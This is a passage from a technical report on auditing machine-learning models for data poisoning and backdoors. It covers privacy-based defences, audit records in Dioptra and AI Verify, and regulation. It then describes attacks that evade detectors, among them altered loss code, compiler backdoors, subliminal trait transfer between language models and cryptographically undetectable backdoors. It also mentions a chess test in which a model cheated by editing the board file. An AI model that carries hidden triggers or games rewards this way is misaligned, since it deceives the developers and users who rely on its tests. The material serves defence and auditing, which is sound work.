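They found a much larger effect, and a helpful one, with differentially private training, which protects privacy by limiting how much each training example can change the weights and then adding noise. They used this method to train a Llama model with 3 billion parameters to classify film-review sentences as positive or negative, after planting a trigger in some of the 67,349 training sentences. The table gives attack success rates in percent.

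| Poisoned sentences | No defence | Strict privacy | Looser privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 67 | 98.9 | 2.0 | 3.6 |
| 673 | 99.95 | 50.2 | 54.7 |
| 3,367 | 100 | 98.6 | 97.3 |

The protection disappears because the limit applies to each example separately, so thousands of poisoned sentences that all push the weights in the same direction can still teach the model the backdoor. A tester who tried only one amount of poison would have judged the defence excellent at 67 sentences or useless at 3,367. The strict setting also lowered clean accuracy by up to 7.6 points, compared with 2.0 for the looser one.

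ONION, a defence designed for this kind of attack, deletes words that look out of place. It kept the attack success rate between 6.8% and 8.3% however many sentences were poisoned, and lowered clean accuracy by roughly two points. The trigger was the meaningless string "cf", which is easy to spot, so the result may not hold for a trigger made of ordinary words.

Filtering data can also reduce accuracy. When Waheed and colleagues removed the 10% of CIFAR-10 training images flagged by their outlier score, accuracy fell from 83.7% to 75.4%, and the model remained about as easy for an attacker to copy.

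The library can't yet combine two defences that both act during training, such as adversarial and private training. A company that uses both has to run its own tests on the combined model. A company that adds or changes a defence therefore has reason to repeat its other release tests, including those for risks the defence wasn't meant to affect.

### What an audit file should hold

An auditor usually arrives after training has ended. The file should let them repeat each test and see which attacks it could have missed. It should contain:

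- the threat model, including who might attack, what they could change and which attacks nobody tested;
- the versions and hashes of the data, code, model, toolkit and framework;
- the random seeds and the result of every run, because averages can hide a lot. With only six poisoned sentences and no defence, Waheed and colleagues' attack succeeded between 2.1% and 33.9% of the time, depending on the seed;
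- the attack settings, which for evasion means the norm, ε, number of steps, restarts and loss, and for poisoning means the trigger, the number of planted examples and their share of the target class;
- the results on clean controls, covering both clean data and models with no backdoor;
- the failures, such as runs that crashed, attacks that didn't work even without a defence, and flags that someone dismissed, with the reason.

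An entry such as "activation clustering found no poisoning" is almost useless to an auditor. A better one, with invented figures, would be: "Activation clustering (ART 1.20.1, distance rule) flagged 410 of 40,000 images. On three clean control sets of the same size, it flagged 380, 395 and 430. In planted tests, it found the yellow square in nine of ten runs and a clean-label trigger in none of ten." The auditor can then see that this detector flags about as many images in clean data, and that the result is no evidence against clean-label poisoning.

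### How Dioptra and AI Verify record the evidence

Dioptra is a free test platform from NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. According to NIST's *Dioptra*, developers can use the platform during development, buyers before a purchase and auditors during an audit. The platform keeps a history of each experiment and its inputs, and automatically saves snapshots so that others can repeat the work.

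NIST's *Workflow Architecture* shows how a tester sets up an adversarial experiment. The tester writes a Python function for each step, such as preparing the data, training the model or creating adversarial examples, and links the functions into a workflow. Running the workflow with particular settings creates a "job". NIST's *Dioptra Components* defines the other parts of the record: artifacts are saved outputs, metrics are numbers attached to a step of a job, and a snapshot is one version of a workflow, artifact or other resource.

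For the road-sign classifier, the settings could include the seed and the number of planted images. The artifacts could be the trained network and the detector's list of flagged images, and the metrics could be clean accuracy and attack success rate after each epoch. An auditor could then run the same job with a new seed.

Dioptra runs whatever Python code it receives, so a complete record can still describe a poor test. The seed won't appear among the job's settings if a programmer writes it into the code or forgets to set one. Access is another weak point. Users have to log in, but NIST lists access controls as "coming soon", and all users currently belong to one public group. A company that uses these records as evidence should limit who can log in and keep a signed copy elsewhere.

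AI Verify is a checklist rather than a system for running experiments. AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Testing Framework* lists external auditors among its intended users. The current version, from May 2025, covers traditional and generative AI. It has 11 principles, such as security and robustness, each with a list of processes and the evidence that would support them. The company answers "yes", "no" or "not applicable" for each process and can add an explanation.

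| Item in the audit file | Where Dioptra keeps it | What AI Verify requires |
|---|---|---|
| Threat model | Nowhere in particular, so the tester has to add it | A security risk assessment |
| Versions | Snapshots | Code version, parameters, hyperparameters and source data for each model version |
| Attack settings and seeds | The job's settings, if the code exposes them | No fixed list of attack settings |
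| Results | Metrics and artifacts | Documented results from testing tools |
| Integrity of files | Snapshots record versions, but a signature needs another tool | Checks of hashes and signatures before deployment and periodically |
| Choice of defences | Only in the code and settings | A record of whether the company adopted training-time defences |

A company can satisfy the requirement in the last row by documenting a decision not to use any training-time defence. That is reasonable, since adversarial training doesn't suit every model, but an auditor shouldn't take a "yes" to mean that the model is robust.

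AI Verify's robustness test for traditional AI is also a weak substitute for an attack, because it only compares accuracy with and without noise added to the data. In the three-value classifier described earlier, the fast gradient method changes the answer at ε = 0.12. If each value instead moved up or down by 0.12 at random, the answer would change only one time in eight. For generative AI, the framework suggests altering prompts with typos, synonyms or adversarial changes, which can be a harder test. In both cases the company reports the measured values, but the framework sets no passing score.

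The foundation also offers a toolkit that runs technical tests and combines the results with the checklist in one report. AI Verify Foundation's *How It Works* explains that the toolkit loads a saved model file and tests it as a black box. The toolkit therefore can't replace activation clustering or any other test that looks inside the network.

According to AI Verify Foundation's *AIVT 2.0 Features*, users can reuse test results across reports. This saves work, but an auditor should compare hashes to check that an old result belongs to the model under review. The file should also record the checklist edition, because the toolkit's documentation gives 85 criteria while the counts on the foundation's website add up to 106.

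### What laws and standards require

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. It names data poisoning, the poisoning of pre-trained components and adversarial examples among the attacks that developers must address where appropriate. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that an amending law has moved the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system.

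NIST's 2025 taxonomy, by Vassilev and colleagues, defines the attacks and discusses the limits of defences. MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue from the US non-profit MITRE, lists the techniques that attackers use against AI systems. ETSI EN 304 223, a European standard, sets baseline security requirements for AI. The AI Testing Guide from OWASP, a software security non-profit, gives practical test procedures.

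| Text | What it requires | Does it name a test? | Does it set a passing score? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Appropriate protection for high-risk systems, including against poisoning and adversarial examples | No | No |
| NIST's 2025 taxonomy | Nothing; it supplies definitions | It describes methods but doesn't prescribe one | No |
| MITRE ATLAS | Nothing; it catalogues attacks and countermeasures | No | No |
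| ETSI EN 304 223 | Security testing before release, among other measures | No particular attack or detector | No |
| OWASP AI Testing Guide | Nothing; it is voluntary | Yes, including tests for evasion and poisoned training data | None with legal force |

A company preparing for Article 15 could use the taxonomy and ATLAS to write its threat model, and use the OWASP guide to choose tests. ATLAS and the guide are both open to revision, so the audit file should give the version of each.

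Since the law sets no passing scores, the company has to choose its own and defend them. For the road-sign classifier, it might require a minimum robust accuracy under AutoAttack at a stated ε, and a detector that finds at least nine in ten planted images while flagging no more than 1% of clean ones. The auditor can then judge whether those scores suit the risk, and use the dates in the file to check that the company set them before it saw the results.

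## Which vulnerabilities can these tools not detect?

A complete audit file lists the attacks that nobody tested, and the toolkits have no test for some of them. Each tool relies on an assumption about where the fault lies. Poison detectors check the stored training examples, most trigger searches look for a pattern that someone could add to an input, and robustness tests cover only changes within a stated limit. If the assumption is wrong, a faulty model can pass. Someone could build tests to close some of these gaps, but no practical test can close the others if certain standard assumptions in cryptography hold.

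### Altered training code

*Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (2020) studies attackers who change the code that computes the loss. During training, the changed code creates poisoned inputs and trains the model on them alongside the ordinary data. The attack is "blind" because the attacker never needs to see the data, the training run or the finished model.

Altering the training code leaves the stored data set clean, so hash checks, label counts, activation clustering and spectral signatures find nothing in it. In the paper's tests, altered code made a model that counts faces also secretly recognise particular people. The code can also train the model to evade known backdoor detectors, so a trigger search that finds nothing in the finished network is only weak evidence that it has no backdoor.

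Ordinary software tests are unlikely to help. According to *Deep Learning Backdoors* (2020), unit tests, which check small pieces of code, miss the change because the added loss is designed to preserve normal training behaviour. Popular code libraries already combine several losses, so one more doesn't stand out. *Blind Backdoors* says code inspection can find the attack, while *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* (2020) says auditing loss code is hard in practice. Both can be true because the malicious lines are readable but may be among tens of thousands of blocks of code.

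A developer can narrow the search by reviewing every change to the loss code and pinning the library to one version. A stronger check is to train a second model with a short, independently written loss function and compare the two models. Repeating the recorded training steps with the same altered code would only reproduce the backdoor.

### Clean data in a harmful order

Training updates the weights after each batch, so the order of the examples affects the result. Suppose a model has a single weight that starts at 0, and each example moves it halfway towards the example's value. The weight ends at 0.75 if the examples arrive in the order 0, 0, 1, 1, but at about 0.19 if they arrive in the order 1, 1, 0, 0.

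An attacker who controls the order of training examples can damage a model without changing any of them. In *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks* (2021), one ordering cut test accuracy by 80 percentage points, to 10.6%, while another cut it by less than two points. An ordinary accuracy test would catch the first attack but could easily miss the second. Checking file hashes and labels would catch neither, because reordering leaves both unchanged.

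The missing check is fairly simple to build. The developer can take the random seed for shuffling from a source that the training supplier doesn't control, record which examples enter each batch, and repeat parts of the run to confirm that the supplier used the resulting order.

### Backdoors in the architecture or the compiler

A model's architecture is the arrangement of operations that use its weights. A compiler turns that arrangement into a fast program for a particular kind of hardware. The survey *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (2025) divides attacks at this level into four groups: added sub-networks, changes made by compilers, changes made by programs that design architectures automatically, and combinations of these.

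The survey describes ImpNet, an attack in which a compromised compiler adds a branch that doesn't depend on the weights. The model's source code looks normal because the branch appears only in the compiled program. Retraining and fine-pruning can't remove the branch because they change only the weights, and a tool that compares weight statistics can't detect it. The survey credits Protect AI, a security company, with the first confirmed examples of compiler-level insertions outside research.

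Even an unmodified compiler can activate a backdoor that detectors have missed. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model*, built models whose triggers had no effect before compilation and which four detectors passed as clean. Official compilers then activated the backdoors. Compilers can change a model's behaviour slightly because computers round numbers during arithmetic, so the order of operations can affect the result. In 32-bit arithmetic, for example, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0, while (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 gives 1.

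The developer should therefore test the compiled version and compare its operations with the intended design. Comparing its answers with the original model's on clean inputs isn't enough, because the two may differ only when the trigger is present. If the compiled program doesn't provide gradients, the tester needs a search method that uses only inputs and outputs, such as DeBackdoor.

### Traits hidden in harmless-looking data

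The attacks above leave the data clean. In subliminal learning, which Alex Cloud and colleagues described in 2025, the data carry the unwanted trait but no single example shows it. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, set out the usual experiment:

1. Researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love an animal, such as owls.
2. The teacher continues lists of numbers.
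3. A filter removes every answer that contains anything except numbers and separators.
4. A "student" model trains on the remaining lists, without the instruction about owls.
5. Researchers ask the student for its favourite animal.

In Cloud and colleagues' tests with GPT-4.1, the student model named the teacher model's favourite animal or tree more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% when the teacher had no favourite, according to Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026). Students also picked up harmful behaviour from a teacher, even after the researchers removed numbers with negative associations.

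The effect occurred mainly when teacher and student were the same model, and a simplified calculation suggests why. Suppose both start with weights Θ₀, and the teacher's weights then change by Δ. For any input, let g be the gradient of the model's output with respect to its weights. The teacher's output now differs from the student's by about g · Δ. If the student trains to reduce the squared difference, one step with learning rate η changes its weights by

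s = η (g · Δ) g

and the overlap between this step and the teacher's change is

s · Δ = η (g · Δ)²

If a student model starts with the same weights as its teacher, a small update from training on the teacher's outputs either moves it partly in the teacher's direction or doesn't move it that way at all, because the overlap between their updates is proportional to a square and can't be negative. This holds even when the inputs are lists of numbers unrelated to the teacher's trait, such as a preference for owls. If the student starts with different weights, its gradient also differs, and the overlap can be positive or negative.

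*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) treats shared starting weights as a requirement for subliminal learning. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) tested this in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* with versions of Pythia, a family of small open language models. They counted the runs in which the student preferred the animal more strongly than every control student did.

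| Teacher and student | Runs above every control | Median increase in those runs (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 |

A shared origin therefore makes the transfer much stronger but isn't necessary. One student with different starting weights and data order gained 61 points, so using an unrelated model doesn't guarantee safety. The medians leave out the less successful runs, so they overstate the typical effect.

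Researchers also disagree about how robust the effect is. It is real, but a small change in the set-up can weaken or remove it. Nief and colleagues found that it disappeared when they retrained all the weights instead of using a LoRA adapter. It also depended on the instructions before the question. One student model answered "wolf" 50.4% of the time with the same instructions as in training, but 12.9% without them. Before training, the figure was 8.9%. Tang and colleagues did find transfer with full retraining, although in a model with only 160 million parameters.

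More complicated behaviour can also pass between models. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a teacher model to answer in French when a prompt contained a female name. A student trained on the teacher's number lists answered in French on 23.5% of prompts with female names and 0.0% of those with male names. Neither the trigger nor the behaviour appeared in the student's training data, so a search for suspicious strings would have found nothing.

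Filtering by meaning fails here because the examples have no suspicious meaning. Statistics for the whole data set may work better. When Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's lists with random numbers that matched only its number frequencies, 40% to 92% of the effect survived in Pythia, but only 5% to 36% in another model family. A tester could compare the teacher's number frequencies with those of an unaltered copy. It is also sensible to record which model wrote each synthetic data set, prefer a teacher from a different family, and test the student for unwanted traits.

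### Poisoned text that survives filtering

*Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur et al., 2026) shows that the problem extends beyond number lists and models from the same family. The poisoned data consisted of short, ordinary answers from a model with a hidden preference, such as for the United Kingdom. Several unrelated models acquired the preference even after references to the target had been removed from the data.

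No filter in the main comparison flagged more than 6% of the poisoned examples, roughly the share that such filters flag in clean data. One of the filters was a language model given an exact description of the attack. The table shows how often, in percent, GPT-4.1 Mini named the target as its favourite after training on the filtered data.

| Defence | Catholicism | Ronald Reagan | Stalin | United Kingdom |
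|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random removal of 10% | 66 | 78 | 59 | 36 |
| Activation clustering | 56 | 64 | 49 | 30 |
| Spectral signatures | 72 | 78 | 65 | 36 |
| Classifier trained on real poison | 34 | 56 | 0 | 36 |
| Paraphrasing every answer | 32 | 24 | 22 | 52 |

Each figure comes from 50 questions, so differences of ten points mean little. Paraphrasing more than halved three of the four rates for this model, though Draganov and colleagues call the reductions marginal. It worked less well on the larger GPT-4.1.

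Activation clustering and spectral signatures were unlikely to detect the poisoning in this test because every example was poisoned, leaving no clean majority for comparison. The attack's strength depended on the poisoned share of the data rather than the number of poisoned examples, unlike that of the backdoors Souly and colleagues studied. Mixing in enough clean data from another source may therefore weaken the attack.

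Asking the trained model directly about its preferences helped in simpler cases. Based on the answers, a language-model judge flagged every model with an ordinary hidden preference, but also 30% of clean controls. The questions worked much less well when the preference appeared only after a trigger.

Paraphrasing is more useful against fixed triggers than against false claims in ordinary prose. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026), trigger strings for harmful requests survived rephrasing in only 6.7% of documents. False claims survived in 65.3%, as expected, because paraphrasing is meant to preserve meaning.

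### Backdoors that cryptography can hide

Failed filters don't show that a better filter is impossible. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, prove limits on every efficient test, including ones that nobody has invented yet. "Efficient" means that the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. A test's advantage is

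|true-positive rate − false-positive rate|

when it has to tell backdoored models from clean ones. A backdoor is undetectable if every efficient test has an advantage close to zero, the same as guessing.

The black-box result covers testers who can only submit inputs and read outputs. It applies to any classifier if one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Much of modern cryptography depends on them. The trigger works like a digital signature. Without the secret key, an efficient search can't find even one input on which the backdoored and original models differ. DeBackdoor and similar tools would fail against such a backdoor with any feasible number of queries.

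This protection applies only to the model's behaviour. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues, 2026) points out that the signature-checking part is easy to find by inspecting the weights. *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks* (2025) describes a version for image classifiers in which checking the signatures took a lot of computation.

The white-box result is stronger, because the tester sees all the weights and the training data. But Goldwasser and colleagues prove it only for two simple kinds of model. One is the Random Fourier Features method, which learns a classifier of the form

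h(x) = sign( Σ wᵢ cos(2π(gᵢ · x + bᵢ)) )

where the program picks the numbers gᵢ and bᵢ at random and learns only the weights wᵢ. The proof assumes that certain problems about lattices, regular grids of points in many dimensions, are hard to solve. The other kind is a network with one hidden layer of random weights. There, the proof assumes that no efficient program can detect a faint pattern in a few coordinates of high-dimensional random data, a problem known as sparse PCA.

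In both cases, the attacker tampers only with the random numbers, so the training data and the rest of the algorithm can be exactly what the customer ordered. Replaying the training would therefore reproduce the backdoor unless the customer supplied or verified the random numbers.

The result also limits robustness certificates. If an efficient program could certify that clean models of this kind have no nearby adversarial examples, it could also detect backdoors, because it would have to reject the backdoored models, in which every input has a nearby adversarial example. No such detector exists under the assumptions, so an efficient program that rejects the backdoored models must also reject almost all the clean ones, though a valid certificate for a particular model still holds.

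Three papers from 2026 extend the work to deeper networks.

| Work | Models covered | Basis for undetectability |
|---|---|---|
| Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* | Deep networks with a fixed, random first layer and limits on later layers | Proof, even against unlimited computation |
| Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026), in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* | Pre-trained image classifiers with added random noise | Proof, if sparse PCA is hard |
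| Eggen and colleagues | ResNet-18 and Vision Transformer image classifiers | Conjecture and tests |

Bogdanov and colleagues' guarantee has a limit. If the first layer reduces n input values to m, the best possible advantage is on the order of √(m/n), ignoring logarithmic factors. Reducing 10,000 values to 100 gives about 0.1, which is small but not zero. Their paper also reports a weakness that Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn pointed out in the 2022 Random Fourier Features backdoor: someone without the key can efficiently find adversarial examples at least as strong as the backdoor's.

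Choudhary and colleagues study the setting closest to that of models people download. Neural Cleanse and two other detectors had an average advantage of only 0.12 against their attack. However, the proof compares the backdoored model with a noisy copy of the clean one. Eggen and colleagues object that such noisy weights don't arise naturally. A buyer who notices unexplained noise could reject the model without knowing whether it hides a backdoor. Clean accuracy also fell by 1.5 to 8.5 percentage points, which might raise suspicion by itself.

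These proofs rule out a detector that works on every backdoor, but they do not show that an ordinary language model contains an undetectable backdoor or that the simple attacks in the toolkits are hard to find.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A defender may still be able to remove a backdoor that nobody can detect, which Or Zamir, who co-wrote the 2022 proofs, compares to washing germs off your hands without seeing them.

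Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, calculate the answer for a suspect input from the model's answers to other, random inputs. Take the three-value classifier described earlier, with the score 2x₁ − x₂ + 0.5x₃ − 0.3. The correct score for x = (0.3, 0.1, 0.4) is 0.4, but suppose a backdoor makes the model return −5. For any a and b, a score of this form satisfies

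F(x) = F(a) + F(b) − F(a + b − x)

If a = (0.5, 0.2, 0.6) and b = (0.2, 0.3, 0.1), the three scores on the right are 0.8, −0.15 and 0.25. The formula gives the correct score, 0.8 − 0.15 − 0.25 = 0.4, without submitting x to the model. If each random query has a 1% chance of a wrong answer, all three are right at least 97% of the time. Repeating the calculation with new random inputs and taking the median makes an error much less likely.

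The method needs only query access, so it works however well the attacker has hidden the backdoor in the weights. But it requires the correct answers to follow a suitable mathematical rule. The proofs cover answers that are close to linear or polynomial functions, or to a class that includes shallow decision trees. Nobody has shown that the correct answers for road signs or ordinary language follow such a rule. The paper also cites a proof by Christiano, Hilton and colleagues that defence is possible under some conditions and impossible under others.

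Randomised smoothing can stop a small trigger from changing the model's answer, but the developer has to know roughly how much the trigger changes the input. It also fails if the attacker has made the model wrong on most inputs near the target.

Fine-tuning is a less reliable way to repair a backdoored model. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues prove that an attacker can rebuild any network so that it gives the same answers but further gradient-based training doesn't change it. If fine-tuning changes none of a model's weights, that is a reason for suspicion. Other repair methods work only after the backdoor has been detected. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026), for example, describes a way to remove backdoors from language models but assumes that the defender already knows the trigger.

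### Situations and faults that nobody specified

A test also needs a description of what to look for, so one that searches for an unusual patch or string may miss a semantic backdoor. This kind of backdoor responds to something that occurs naturally in an input, such as a person's name in a review. In *Blind Backdoors*, such a trigger made a classifier label reviews as positive without the attacker having to alter the text.

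Random testing is slow to find rare situations. In Dubiński and colleagues' experiment, 12 prompts with female names would give a 95% chance of at least one French answer. If only one prompt in a thousand contained such a name, a tester would need about 12,700 prompts for the same chance. Testing pairs of prompts that differ in one detail, such as whether a name is male or female, is much more efficient, but someone first has to think of that detail.

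Robustness tests also don't measure how a model responds to large stickers, rotations or other changes outside the tested limit. They check only whether small changes alter the answer. Bogdanov and colleagues study the reverse fault, in which two very different inputs produce almost the same output. This could cause a face-recognition system to mistake one person for another. A tester can check known pairs of different inputs, but under the paper's assumptions, no efficient search can find the pairs created by the backdoor it describes.

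Some faults involve no attacker. The survey of architectural backdoors cites 269 published models that leaked information between users' inputs because of a poorly designed operation, which a poison detector would not have found in the training data.

Checking training records for tampering also wouldn't reveal misleading rewards, because every reward can match the developers' rule exactly. Suppose developers reward a model for winning a game but leave the file that stores the board open to editing. The model could learn to edit the file instead of playing better. In a chess test of this kind, the base model that Dubiński and colleagues used tried to cheat in 10.9% of games before they trained it, and in 58.3% after training on number lists from a teacher model that cheated. To find this problem, developers have to examine how the model earned its highest scores and test it on tasks where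 cheating is possible.

| Class | Why the tools miss it | Engineering or principle? | Best available check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered training code | The poisoned inputs exist only during training | Engineering | Review the loss code and retrain with independent code |
| Harmful data order | Every example is clean | Engineering | Use an independent shuffling seed and record the order |
| Architecture or compiler backdoor | The fault lies outside the weights or appears only after compilation | Engineering | Compare operations with the design and test the compiled version |
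| Hidden traits in harmless-looking data | No single example looks suspicious | Unknown; no proof rules out a better test | Record the data's source, compare whole data sets and test the trained model |
| Signature-based backdoor | Nobody can find the trigger by queries without the key | Principle for query-only tests | Inspect the weights and architecture |
| White-box undetectable backdoor | No efficient test can tell the weights from clean ones | Principle, for the models that the proofs cover | Train with trusted code, data and random numbers |
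| Trigger that is a situation | The tests may never include that situation | Engineering for situations that testers can name | Compare prompts that differ in one detail |
| Change outside the tested limit | The threat model excludes it | Mostly engineering; principle for some planted faults | Test larger changes and pairs of different inputs |
| Misleading reward | Nobody tampered with the data | Engineering | Examine high-scoring runs and test where cheating is possible |
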